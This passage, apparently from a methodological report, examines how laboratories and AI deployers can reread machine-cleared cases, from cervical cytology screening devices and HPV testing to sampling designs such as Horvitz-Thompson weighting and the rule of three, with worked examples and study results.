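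That conclusion may be right about the reliability of a negative result, but it is little evidence on whether the machine reads slides better than a person. The machine clears only the slides it scores lowest, while people must also judge the difficult ones. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 slides in the machine's pile are abnormal, compared with 80 in every 1,000 elsewhere. The machine clears its whole pile, so it misses 2 per 1,000 negative results. A cytotechnologist who finds 76 of the 80 misses 4 among 924 negatives, or about 4 per 1,000. Later disease is then about half as common in the machine group, even though the same cytotechnologist, given the machine's pile, might well have found both abnormal slides in it. To compare the two as readers, researchers would need human readings of the 8,130 slides.

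The groups may also have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned women to them at random. The manual group contained more than twice as many slides as the laboratories had scanned, so most of its slides must have come from outside the scanned batch.

Both groups had also tested negative on a further quality-control screen. In Wales this was probably the 60-second look that laboratories gave every negative slide. The comparison excluded any misses that this screen caught, so CAESAR measured the machine together with a human check. A laboratory that archives machine-cleared slides without a human reading them should expect more later disease than the study found, but these results don't show how much more.

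The short follow-up is another weakness. According to Castanon, Wales invited women for screening every three years at the time. Many women in both groups would not have had another smear within two years, and some not within three, so any lesions they had would not have been found. The machine group's 8,130 women are also too few to compare cancer rates usefully. If one woman in 4,000 developed cancer in that period, the group would contain about two cases, and chance alone could easily make that zero or four.

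### The Welsh check on one cleared slide in five

Wales began to use FocalPoint routinely in October 2012. Castanon reports that only about 20 percent of the samples the machine identified as negative required a manual check before the negative report went out. The American approval did not require laboratories to check any of these slides, whereas in CAESAR every slide in the machine group had a quality-control screen. The validation therefore supports a safer procedure than the one Wales used for the other 80 percent.

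Castanon does not explain how laboratories chose the 20 percent. Random selection would have let Wales estimate how many abnormal slides the machine was clearing and notice if the number rose, for example after a change in staining. If laboratories took the highest-scoring fifth of the cleared slides, or those from women with some risk factor, they would have found more of the abnormal slides the machine had missed but learned less about the slides they did not recheck. A fixed fifth from each batch could have served as a random sample if the order of the slides was unrelated to the women's risk.

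In either case the check came before the report, so women in the selected fifth got a human reading. The quality of that reading is less certain. A reader who knows that the machine ranked a slide among the least suspicious has even more reason to expect nothing than one checking a colleague's work. When the Welsh programme started in 1999, at least two laboratories mixed known positive slides into those awaiting the 60-second look, to test whether reviewers would notice them. The same test would suit machine-cleared slides, where real positives are so rare that a reviewer may go weeks without finding one.

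### Slides that a person sees only in part

In many laboratories, a person makes the final decision but a machine selects what that person looks at. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* describes one such machine, the ThinPrep Integrated Imager. It images all the cells on a liquid-based slide in about 90 seconds and uses features of the cells and the darkness of their nuclei to find the most relevant ones. It stores the coordinates of 22 fields and then moves the microscope to each in turn. If the cytotechnologist marks a field as abnormal, the device guides a review of the whole slide. Otherwise, the reading ends after the 22 fields.

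A person signs off every slide, but on a negative slide that person has seen only a fraction of the cells. According to Pantanowitz and colleagues, systems of this type reduce the area reviewed by about 70 percent. In effect, the machine has cleared the rest of the slide. An abnormal slide can now be missed because the machine did not select the fields with the abnormal cells, or because the cytotechnologist saw those cells and thought them normal.

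Rescreening should catch errors by both the machine and the first reader, so the second reader should examine the whole slide. A second reader who views only the same 22 fields can correct a colleague's judgement but cannot find cells that the machine left out. CDC's advice that a rescreen should follow the same procedure as the original screening made sense when the original was a full manual reading. When a machine selects the fields, following that advice would hide the misses caused by the machine. Full rereading takes longer, and under the FDA's counting formula a slide read in full uses twice as much of the daily limit as one viewed only in the selected fields. Because the device keeps the coordinates, the second reader can also record whether the abnormal cells lay inside the 22 fields, so that the laboratory knows whether to retrain its staff or investigate the machine.

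Hologic's main trial of the system's predecessor, the ThinPrep Imaging System, included a check of a random sample of cleared slides. Four American laboratories read 9,550 eligible slides manually and then, 48 days later, with the imager. A panel of three pathologists determined the true diagnosis of every slide on which the two readings differed or that both had called abnormal. Both readings were negative for 8,550 slides. The panel reviewed a random 5 percent of these, or 428 slides, and found ASCUS in three.

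Scaled up, three in 428 means about 60 abnormal slides that both methods had missed. With so few cases the true number could plausibly be 20 or 150. The analysts used the sample to adjust their estimates for both methods, and without it the shared misses would have counted as correct negatives. These are the adjusted sensitivities:

| Abnormality | Manual reading | With the imager |
|---|---|---|
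| ASCUS or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| LSIL or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The lower rows also include slides that readers did not clear. For example, the last row counts it as a failure when a reader calls an HSIL slide LSIL, although the woman will still have follow-up.

In contrast, MAVARIC, which also tested this system, found that automation-assisted reading detected less disease than manual reading. Its result deserves more weight for serious lesions because it relied on biopsies, while Hologic's panel judged only the slides. In Hologic's comparison of the Integrated Imager with the older system, sensitivity for ASCUS or worse rose from 86.0 to 89.8 percent. This result is harder to apply to routine work because half of the 2,520 slides were abnormal, and readers who expect abnormalities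 that often are less likely to overlook one.

The newer Genius Digital Diagnostics System makes a digital image of the slide, and an AI algorithm selects cells for the reader to review on a screen. Hologic (2024) instructs users to examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are uncertain of the diagnosis after the digital review. This safeguard depends on the selected cells looking odd. If the algorithm misses the abnormal cells and selects only normal ones, the reader has no reason to be uncertain and doesn't examine the glass slide. A laboratory that wants to know how often this happens has to fully read the glass slides from a random sample of Genius negatives.

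Technical failures are a smaller concern because staff can see them. CAP Today's *Technical considerations during validation of Genius digital diagnostic system* (2026) summarises a test on 909 archived slides, of which 21 initially failed to produce an image and 13 could not be scanned at all. Slides that cannot be scanned go to a person with a microscope. They should not be counted as machine-cleared cases, since the algorithm never analysed them.

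AI help may well improve average accuracy. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports a multicentre randomised crossover trial in which readers assisted by a deep-learning system detected more abnormal slides than readers using a microscope alone, with similar specificity and in much less time. A laboratory that adopts such a system still needs to know what the system misses with the laboratory's own stains, scanner and patients.

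### Rereading every slide with AI help

If AI makes reading quicker, a laboratory might reread everything instead of a sample. CorePlus, a private laboratory in Puerto Rico, has done this with a system called Techcyte SureView. The algorithm picks out objects of interest from a digital image of each slide, and a person reviews them. Rivera Rolon, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) report the validation in *Implementing 100% quality control in a cervical cytology workflow*. Five of the nine authors work for CorePlus and the other four for Techcyte, which makes the system, so all nine had an interest in a good result.

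The study used 1,442 archived slides. A cytopathologist who had originally diagnosed them under the microscope reread them with SureView more than a month later, and two pathologists settled any disagreement. With the better of two scanning methods, the AI-assisted reading had a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 99 percent for ASCUS or worse. With the other method, sensitivity was only 53 percent. Reviewing a case took 1 minute and 52 seconds on average.

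The AI-assisted reading called 24 abnormal slides negative, and all 24 were ASCUS, a mild abnormality. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study included only two slides with HSIL and none with squamous cancer, too few to estimate how often the system would miss either.

The 82 percent figure probably overstates how well the system catches first readers' errors. The study tested it on a typical mix of slides, where a person had already found most of the abnormalities, and slides that a competent person has misread are harder. The pathologists also reviewed only the slides on which the two readings disagreed. If both readings were negative, the study counted the slide as truly negative without further checking, but the ThinPrep trial had sampled slides of this kind and found missed abnormalities.

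Even so, rereading everything could catch many more misses than rereading a tenth. In the example of 9,400 cleared slides with 50 misses, a system that recognised 82 percent of the misses would find 41, and one that recognised only 40 percent would find 20. A random tenth contains about five. Rereading every slide would take about 290 hours at the speed CorePlus reported, compared with 80 to 160 hours for full manual rereading of a random tenth. The method has the same weakness for measurement as the British quick look, so the laboratory would still have to reread in full a random sample of the slides that passed both readings.

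It also matters that people read first at CorePlus, because a person at a microscope and an algorithm analyzing a digital image are likely to miss different things. That makes each a useful check on the other. If a laboratory used the same algorithm to select cells for both readings, the second reading would tend to miss the same cells as the first.

### HPV testing takes over as the first reader

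Testing for the human papillomavirus (HPV) is now replacing much of this work. In 2014 the FDA approved the first HPV test for first-line screening, as described in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. Wales switched to first-line HPV testing in 2018, and laboratories there have since usually examined cells only from women who test positive for the virus. In 2018/19, the transition year, cytology made up only 37.5 percent of Welsh screening tests, and the four remaining cytology laboratories merged into one. Castanon wrote that no-further-review technology may become obsolete once HPV testing is fully in place and the cytology workload has shrunk.

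A machine saves less work when there are fewer slides to read. The mix of slides has also changed. Welsh laboratories reported high-grade changes in an average of 1.3 percent of adequate samples from 2001/02 to 2017/18, and in 2.6 percent in 2018/19. FocalPoint's approval was based on a large pool of low-risk slides, of which the lowest-scoring quarter could safely go unread. When nearly every slide comes from a woman with a known infection, far fewer can be left unread with the same confidence.

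HPV testing also clears cases without a human reading a slide, and it clears more of them than slide-reading machines do. Laboratories usually make no slide for a woman who tests negative, so there is nothing to reread. To look for misses by rescreening, a laboratory would have to prepare slides from a random sample of HPV-negative specimens while the leftover liquid was still usable.

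## Choosing which cleared cases to reread

A laboratory with time to reread a tenth of its cleared slides can choose them at random, pick the ones most likely to have been cleared by mistake, or do some of both. Studies of AutoPap 300 QC and PAPNET in the 1990s provide the best evidence on how many more misses targeted selection finds than random selection.

### Slides picked by AutoPap

Laboratories could set AutoPap 300 QC to select the highest-scoring 10, 15 or 20 percent of cleared slides for rereading, as McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999) explain in *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a review for the US government.

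*The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) compared AutoPap's selection of slides with a random tenth at six centres. Each day, each centre took a block of up to 150 consecutive negative slides, for a total of 14,914. AutoPap scored every slide and cytotechnologists reread them all, so the researchers could count misses both inside and outside the machine's selection. The highest-scoring tenth held 35 percent of all misses and 52 percent of those that were LSIL or worse. Patten worked for NeoPath, the manufacturer, but the design was a fair test of selection.

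In a companion study, Patten and colleagues tested the machine on slides that laboratories had already found to be abnormal, alongside matched negatives. Among recent cases, the top 10 percent of scores included 80.7 percent of the HSIL slides, 53.7 percent of the LSIL slides and 37.6 percent of the ASCUS slides. McCrory and colleagues similarly wrote that AutoPap's selection should contain 70 to 80 percent of the abnormal slides that people had overlooked, but the trial found half that at a 10 percent selection rate.

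Much of the gap is probably due to severity, because the slides that people miss are mostly mild, and for mild abnormalities the archive figures are close to the trial's. An HSIL slide that a person missed may also be harder for the machine than one that a person caught, but the trial's combined figure for LSIL and worse cannot show whether this is so.

A smaller Korean evaluation seems more favorable to the machine at first. In *Clinical Experience and Sensitivity of the AutoPap 300 QC System*, Hong, Park and colleagues (1998) had people reread 1,680 cleared smears. They found 37 misses, 23 of them in the tenth of slides that AutoPap ranked highest. That tenth contained 62 percent of the misses, about six times the yield of random selection, although the article gives the figure as eight.

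Results were much weaker in routine use at the same hospital, where AutoPap identified only 38 misses among 18,592 cleared smears. If those smears had contained misses at the same rate as the 1,680, and AutoPap had again selected 62 percent of them, reviewers would have had about 250 to find. Perhaps the 1,680 smears contained unusually many misses, or perhaps reviewers in routine work overlooked most of the abnormal slides that AutoPap selected.

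Another laboratory used AutoPap scores together with clinical risk to choose which negative smears to reread. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall, 1999) compares six months of this method with the preceding year, when the laboratory had selected slides at random or because the patient was at high risk. After allowing for volume, the new method found 2.3 times as many atypical smears, 2.8 times as many LSIL and 5.6 times as many HSIL. But the laboratory reread 7,965 of its 31,240 negative smears, about a quarter. If it had reread a much smaller share the year before, part of the gain came from rereading more slides rather than from selecting them better.

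### Images picked by PAPNET

PAPNET left more of the choice to a person. It scanned each cleared slide, and a neural network picked the 128 images most likely to show abnormal cells. A cytotechnologist viewed these on a screen and decided whether the slide needed another look under the microscope.

In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, Koss, Sherman and colleagues tested PAPNET on 487 earlier smears from 228 women later found to have a high-grade precancer or invasive cancer. The smears came from ten laboratories, and all had been reported as negative. With PAPNET, the researchers found an abnormality in the earlier smears of 72 women (32 percent), or 44 women if they left out the debatable atypical categories. They also examined 9,666 consecutive negative smears as controls and, to their surprise, found squamous lesions in 127 of them (1.3 percent). The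 yield of quality-control rescreening with PAPNET was 5.1 times the yield in several of the laboratories' past records.

The comparison with past records is the weak part, because people taking part in a study of missed cancers may call more smears abnormal than they usually would. According to The Gray Sheet, the FDA nevertheless let the manufacturer advertise a stronger claim, that its product finds at least 7.1 times as many misses as manual re-examination of the same number of smears.

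The main objection to PAPNET was that its extra findings were mild and expensive. O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, applied it to 5,478 negative smears from US Air Force clinics. Cytotechnologists sent 1,614 slides (29 percent) back to the microscope, and a panel reclassified six, five as ASCUS and one as atypical glandular cells. None showed a squamous lesion, although the woman with the glandular finding turned out to have a low-grade one. Each additional finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781. JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a press summary of the study, compares the higher figure with $1,065 for manual rescreening. That comparison is somewhat biased against PAPNET, because the smears had already been through a first reading and random rescreening, which may have removed the easier misses.

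*Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996), a larger study, did find serious lesions. It used PAPNET to rescreen 54,658 negative smears at a Sydney laboratory and reclassified 266. Of these, 217 were LSIL and 32 ASCUS, so the objection that most findings are mild applies here too. But 17 were HSIL, and biopsies confirmed 15 of those. Including women whose smears had looked milder, biopsies found 22 high-grade lesions that manual screening had missed, or about one for every 2,500 smears. At that rate, the Air Force sample would have contained about two, and could easily have contained none by chance. O'Leary and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence of cost in a low-risk population but weak evidence of how often PAPNET finds a serious lesion that manual screening missed.

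FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) describes PAPNET as an adjunct to mandated rescreening, so a laboratory that used it still had to draw its random 10% sample. AutoPap could replace the random draw, but FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) states that it was not meant to replace the rereading of high-risk cases. PAPNET's approval ended in June 2009, according to FDA records.

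### Selection by the patient's risk

A laboratory can also use what it knows about the patients, instead of a machine, to choose slides to reread. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) sorted 11 clinics by how often their smears were abnormal. The laboratory reread all negative smears from clinics with rates above 20 percent, and 5 percent of those from the rest. This gave a "false negative fraction" of 5.9 percent, compared with 3 percent when it reread a random tenth of all negatives.

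Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three methods of finding misses in a year's work of 6,135 smears. Random review of a tenth of the negatives found 7 misses. Rereading by clinical risk criteria found 32 but took twice as long, finding a little over twice as many per hour. Rapid prescreening, a quick look at every smear before the routine reading, found 132 in the same time as the risk-based rereading.

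A laboratory that only wants to catch misses should take that last result seriously before investing in any kind of selection. The random tenth also turned up fewer misses than it should have. Routine screening had a sensitivity of 71.3 percent in the study, rising to 92.2 percent with the 132 extra findings, which implies about 180 misses in all. A random tenth should have contained about 18, but the reviewers found 7. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, but the reviewers probably overlooked several misses too.

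Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008) also raise an ethical objection in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, asking why only 10 percent of women should receive this level of care. If the purpose is care, rereading a random tenth of smears is hard to defend because it ignores which women need it most. It is easier to defend as a way to measure the laboratory's errors, which benefits everyone whose smear the laboratory reads.

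### What a targeted sample leaves out

Targeted rereading works because misses are unevenly spread. If one slide in 50 is a miss in one part of the file and one in 2,000 in another, a reader will find 40 times as many misses per hour in the first part. But a count from the first part cannot show how many misses are in the second.

Patten and colleagues knew that AutoPap's selection held 35 percent of the misses in the six-centre trial only because people had also reread the other 90 percent of slides. Suppose a laboratory rereads only the top tenth and finds 35 misses. It could estimate a total of 100 misses using the trial's percentage, or 56 using Hong and colleagues' 62 percent. Neither percentage may apply to this laboratory's stains, staff and patients, and the laboratory can't tell from the top tenth alone which is closer.

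Applying the rate found in the selected cases to all cases can overstate the total by orders of magnitude, as Leipus (2026) explains in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a thesis on detecting fraud and harmful content.

The score may also be poor at detecting some kinds of case. In the archive study, the tenth of slides that AutoPap ranked highest included 81 percent of HSIL slides but only 27 to 34 percent of slides with atypical glandular cells. A laboratory that reread only the slides AutoPap selected would find few missed glandular abnormalities and might conclude that its staff rarely missed them.

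This problem is much more serious when the score comes from the first reader itself, for instance if a laboratory used a primary screening machine's own scores to choose which machine-cleared slides to reread. Ranking cleared cases by that score puts the borderline ones that the machine almost flagged first. If the machine failed to recognise an abnormality at all, the case scores close to zero and comes last. A second system built differently, or facts such as the patient's history, can move some of these cases up. Of the methods here, only random selection gives them the same chance of being reread as any other cleared case, whatever the reason for the miss.

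### Weighting the findings

A stratified sample combines the two approaches. The laboratory divides the cleared cases into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each at a different rate. It then weights each miss by one over the probability that the case would be selected. If the laboratory rereads one case in ten from a stratum, each miss found there stands for ten. If it rereads all of them, each miss stands only for itself. The estimated total is the sum of the weights,

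estimated misses = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the misses found and π*ᵢ* is the probability of selecting case *i*. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average as long as every cleared case has a known probability above zero and the second reader makes no mistakes.

Weighting misses this way would let a laboratory use the scheme in *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses* to estimate how many cases were missed, provided it drew its 5 percent at random. A miss from a high-risk clinic would count once and a miss from any other clinic 20 times. A laboratory under the American rule could apply the same weighting to the high-risk cases it adds to its random tenth.

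Suppose a first reader has cleared 100,000 cases. Of these, 5,000 have high scores and a false omission rate of 2 percent, so they contain 100 misses. The other 95,000 have a rate of 0.05 percent and contain about 48, which makes the true total about 148. The laboratory can reread 3,000 cases. The last column of the table gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true total.

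| High-score cases reread | Other cases reread | Misses in the sample, on average | Weight of a high-score miss | Weight of another miss | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (uniform sample) | 2,850 | 4 | 33 | 33 | 69 |
| 750 | 2,250 | 16 | 6.7 | 42 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 2.5 | 95 | 68 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 60 | 1.7 | none | no estimate possible |

The split of 2,000 and 1,000 finds about ten times as many misses as the uniform sample, but its estimate of the total is hardly any better. The high-score part is precise, since 40 misses, each counted as 2.5, give 100. The other part is imprecise because its 1,000 cases contain half a miss on average. About 61 percent of the time they contain none, and the estimate is around 100. One miss raises it to 195, and two raise it to 290. The method is correct on average, but most samples give a total about a third too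 low.

If the laboratory ignored the weights, it would greatly overestimate the number of misses. Scaling up from 40 misses in 3,000 cases to 100,000 cases would give over 1,300 misses instead of 148.

The best split for estimating the total number of misses puts about three-quarters of the effort into the low-score cases, even though nearly all of them are fine. It still finds four times as many misses as a uniform sample. A laboratory that cares mostly about catching misses will move effort towards the high-score cases and accept a less precise estimate of the total. The example assumes a score that is better than AutoPap's at identifying misses. The top 5 percent of cases hold two-thirds of the misses in the example, whereas the top 10 percent held about a third in the six-centre trial.

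The sample of other cases can also reveal new problems. Suppose the first reader begins to miss a new kind of case and gives those cases low scores, so the false omission rate among the 95,000 rises tenfold to 0.5 percent, or 475 misses. Rereading 3,000 high-score cases would still find about 60 misses. The 1,000 cases drawn from the rest would contain about five instead of the usual none or one, which is enough to prompt an investigation.

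### A separate probability for every case

Strata use a score coarsely, since a case just above the boundary may be much more likely to be selected than one just below it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a smoother version that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Such content is rare, so a plain random sample contains little of it.

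Each item gets a sampling weight

*w* = *C*(*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is the number of times people viewed it that day, *s* is a risk score from an existing safety model, and γ sets how strongly the sample leans towards high scores. The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps every item selectable, however harmless its score. An AI model then labels the sampled items, and the analysts divide each finding by its draw probability. A laboratory that wanted every case to count equally would leave out *C*.

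At Pinterest, including the score in the weights raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the rule. Dobi and colleagues also simulated a case with 300,000 items, 0.5 percent of them rule-breaking, and 10,000 labels. Moving from γ = 0, where the score has no influence, to γ = 1 raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the range of estimates by about 46 percent. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the range by roughly another 15 percent.

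With γ = 4, breaches made up a fifth of the sample, but the range of estimates was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1. If two items have equal views and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the first is 90 times as likely to be drawn with γ = 1, and about 650,000 times as likely with γ = 4 and the simulation's floor of one in a million. If the second item is drawn anyway and is a breach, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate, as in the two-stratum example. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that yields enough positive cases.

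Their simulation also tested a score that had become less accurate. The estimates stayed correct on average, to within 0.3 percent, but their range grew by 27 percent under moderate deterioration and by 63 percent under severe deterioration. This is an advantage over reading only the top scores, which can overlook misses without warning if the score gets worse, but it depends on large samples. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each rule in its typical configurations, so it regularly finds breaches with low scores. A laboratory that rereads 3,000 cases may find no low-scoring misses for months, and the estimate from its one sample may be far from the true value even if the method is correct on average.

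Whichever version a laboratory uses, it should store each case's selection probability when it draws the sample. If it later updates the score and recalculates the probabilities, the weights will no longer match how it chose the cases. Pinterest keeps these records, and when it changes the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that the estimates agree.

### Selection the first reader cannot predict

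These calculations all assume that the first reader treats selected and unselected cases alike, which is less likely if the reader knows in advance which cases were selected. In the earlier example of 9,400 cleared slides with 50 misses, suppose the cytotechnologist can tell which tenth a colleague will reread and makes half as many errors there. The sample then contains two or three misses instead of five, and the laboratory estimates a total of about 25 misses, although there are about 47. Rereading more slides would not correct this, because the sample no longer represents the rest of the slides.

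The first reader may be able to predict which cases will be reread, even if nobody leaks a list. If the laboratory takes every tenth slide, the reader can count slides, and if it always rereads the negatives from one clinic, the reader can check the label. A rule based on visible features, such as heavy inflammation, is also easy to learn from experience. The simplest remedy is to draw the sample after the first reader has recorded a result, using random numbers the reader can't access. If the laboratory rereads every case in a high-risk group, it should give those cases a weight of one and not use them to judge how carefully the reader handles the others.

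Expecting a check on every case affects attention differently. In Sydney, Farnsworth and colleagues had the impression that cytologists became more cautious because they knew PAPNET would examine all their negative smears. They did not measure this, but any extra care would have applied to every slide. Rereading a random tenth can have that effect on the whole caseload only if the screener cannot rule out any slide being chosen.

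If the people who adjust the machine know that reviewers always sample from the same clinics or the same kinds of task, they can tune it to perform well there, perhaps without noticing that it has become worse elsewhere. After each change, the laboratory should draw a fresh sample rather than judge the new settings on the cases that guided the change.

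## Deciding how many cleared cases to reread

How many cleared cases a laboratory should reread depends on whether it wants to correct the AI's misses or only estimate how many there are. Correcting them requires rereading a large share of the cleared cases. For an estimate, the laboratory needs a large enough sample, and the required size hardly depends on the total number of cleared cases.

### The share of misses that rereading removes

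If a laboratory picks cleared cases at random, then on average

share of misses removed = *f* × *s*,

where *f* is the sampling fraction and *s* is the second reader's sensitivity, meaning the share of the misses in the sample that this reader recognises. Suppose 10,000 cleared slides contain 50 misses. A random 10 percent contains about 5 of them, and a second reader who recognises 70 percent finds 3 or 4. More than 46 stay in the file. Even a perfect reader would leave 45.

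A sensitivity of 70 percent may be too high. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from the trial of AutoPap as a primary screener. Routine manual rescreening missed 73 percent of the abnormal slides at the ASCUS threshold and detected only 11. With *s* at 27 percent and *f* at 10 percent, rescreening removes 2.7 percent of the misses. The first readers' miss rate was less than a third of the rescreeners', or at most about 24 percent, so by the formula, rescreening should lower it by no more than 0.7 percentage points. The measured fall was less than 1 point. Rescreening directed by AutoPap detected 80 abnormal slides and lowered the miss rate by 5.7 points.

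The formula also helps to judge the British quick look at every negative slide. Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies of the method in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*. They calculated that the quick look would find 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as fully rereading a random tenth, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones. Since the quick look covers ten times as many slides, a ratio of 4.7 implies that it catches a little under half of the misses that a full reading would. The data on full rereading came from older results in seven publications, so the ratio partly reflects differences between laboratories. But the advantage is large enough that a laboratory interested only in catching misses should prefer the quick look.

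### What a given number of readings can show

When a laboratory estimates its false omission rate *p* from *n* random readings out of *N* cleared cases, the standard error is

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) ].

The size of the file affects only the last factor, which is close to 1 unless the laboratory rereads much of the file. With a false omission rate of 0.5 percent, rereading 1,000 of 10,000 cleared cases (10 percent) gives a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, and rereading 1,000 of a million (0.1 percent) gives 0.22 points.

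Miss rates from small samples vary widely. CDC's table of rescreening studies gives a range of 0 to 17 percent for quarterly random samples at a community hospital. This is presumably the miss rate, since a laboratory is unlikely to find that 17 percent of its randomly chosen negative smears were abnormal. A large independent laboratory, with random samples drawn from 15 years and at least a million slides, had miss rates of 4 to 11 percent. The hospital's wider range doesn't necessarily mean its staff were less consistent, because a few more or fewer misses can change a quarterly rate that much.

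When misses are very rare, the sample may contain none at all. The chance that one randomly chosen case is not a miss is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* cases in a row are not misses is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the chance of drawing at least one miss is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The table shows this chance for three false omission rates. The last column gives the highest rate still plausible if none of the reread cases is a miss.

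| Cases reread | 1 miss in 200 | 1 miss in 1,000 | 1 miss in 10,000 | 95% upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63% | 9.5% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

If 1 in 200 cleared cases is a miss, a laboratory that rereads 1,000 of them at random will almost certainly draw at least one miss. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of drawing any is less than 10 percent.

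The upper limits come from the rule of three, which estimates the highest rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. If *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of cases reread, setting (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations.

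The table assumes that the second reader recognises every miss. If the reader recognises only a share *s* of misses, *p* becomes *sp* in the formula and the upper limit becomes 3/(*sn*). For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one miss in 1,000 readings falls from 63 to 50 percent if the reader's sensitivity is 70 percent. It falls to 24 percent at the 27 percent sensitivity that Renshaw and colleagues measured.

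### Clusters, drift and new versions

If reviewers draw individual cases at random from the whole file, the chances in the table hold even when misses cluster. Misses often cluster because they have a common cause. Prove AI, a company that builds auditing tools for AI, gives the example of a program that reads invoices. If it misreads the tax field in one supplier's layout, it will probably do so on every invoice from that supplier, and an update can introduce a new error on a particular date. The company concludes that the usual arithmetic fails because it assumes independent errors, but this is only partly right, since the arithmetic doesn't need that assumption when cases are drawn at random.

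The arithmetic fails when reviewers draw cases in batches. Suppose a file covers 200 days with 500 cleared cases each, and all 100 of its misses happened on one day because of a staining fault. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 63 percent chance of including at least one miss. If the reviewers instead read 50 cases from each of 20 randomly chosen days, they still read 1,000 cases but have only a 10 percent chance of picking the bad day.

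Clustering also changes how a laboratory should respond to a miss. Prove AI describes a sample of 200 invoices out of 40,000 in which the three wrong invoices all have the same layout. The error rate could be close to 100 percent for that layout and close to zero elsewhere. Rereading another 200 random invoices would reveal little more, while checking every invoice with that layout would expose the problem. A laboratory that finds a miss should look at other slides from the same day, clinic and stain batch, and keep these extra readings out of its random sample.

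A clean record applies only to the cases from which the laboratory drew the sample. If the first reader in the earlier example keeps a miss rate of 7.7 percent while prevalence doubles from 6.5 to 13 percent, the false omission rate rises from 0.5 to about 1.1 percent. Last year's upper limit then no longer applies, even though the reader has not changed.

Overall figures can hide such a change. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI system that sorts lung cancer patients by their risk of a later event. The system releases some patients without human review, and flags or defers the rest to a doctor. It sets its threshold so that its output includes the true outcome for at least 90 percent of patients overall. About 23 percent of the patients had the event, a smaller share than in the group used to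 build the model. The system could make all its errors among that 23 percent, so the guarantee ensures correct coverage for only 56 percent of them (1 − 0.10/0.228). When Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for the lower prevalence, fewer patients needed review because the system released more of them, including some who had the event. A falling review workload is therefore a reason to reread more released cases.

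A new version of the model restarts the count. If a company has 30,000 clean readings but has updated its model every month for ten months, only about 3,000 of them apply to the current version. The upper limit for that version is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for all 30,000 readings. Small updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but the company cannot know that without checking.

The company can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same recent cases. Humans have already given verdicts on the cases that the old version flagged, so the company needs no new readings to count how many of them the new version misses. The new version's other misses are among the cases that the old version cleared, and the company has already measured the false omission rate for that group. This works only for the kinds of case in the test batch, so the company still needs fresh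 samples once the new version is in use.

### Minimum numbers for subgroups

A good average can hide very poor results in a subgroup. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that a Montreal laboratory found 85 to 88 percent of abnormal smears in two successive periods, while individual cytotechnologists found 64 to 100 percent. Some of that range is chance, since one of them reviewed only 281 cases, which would include about nine abnormal ones at the laboratory's average rate of abnormal smears.

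AI systems can be just as uneven. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tested a system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across the 28 categories.

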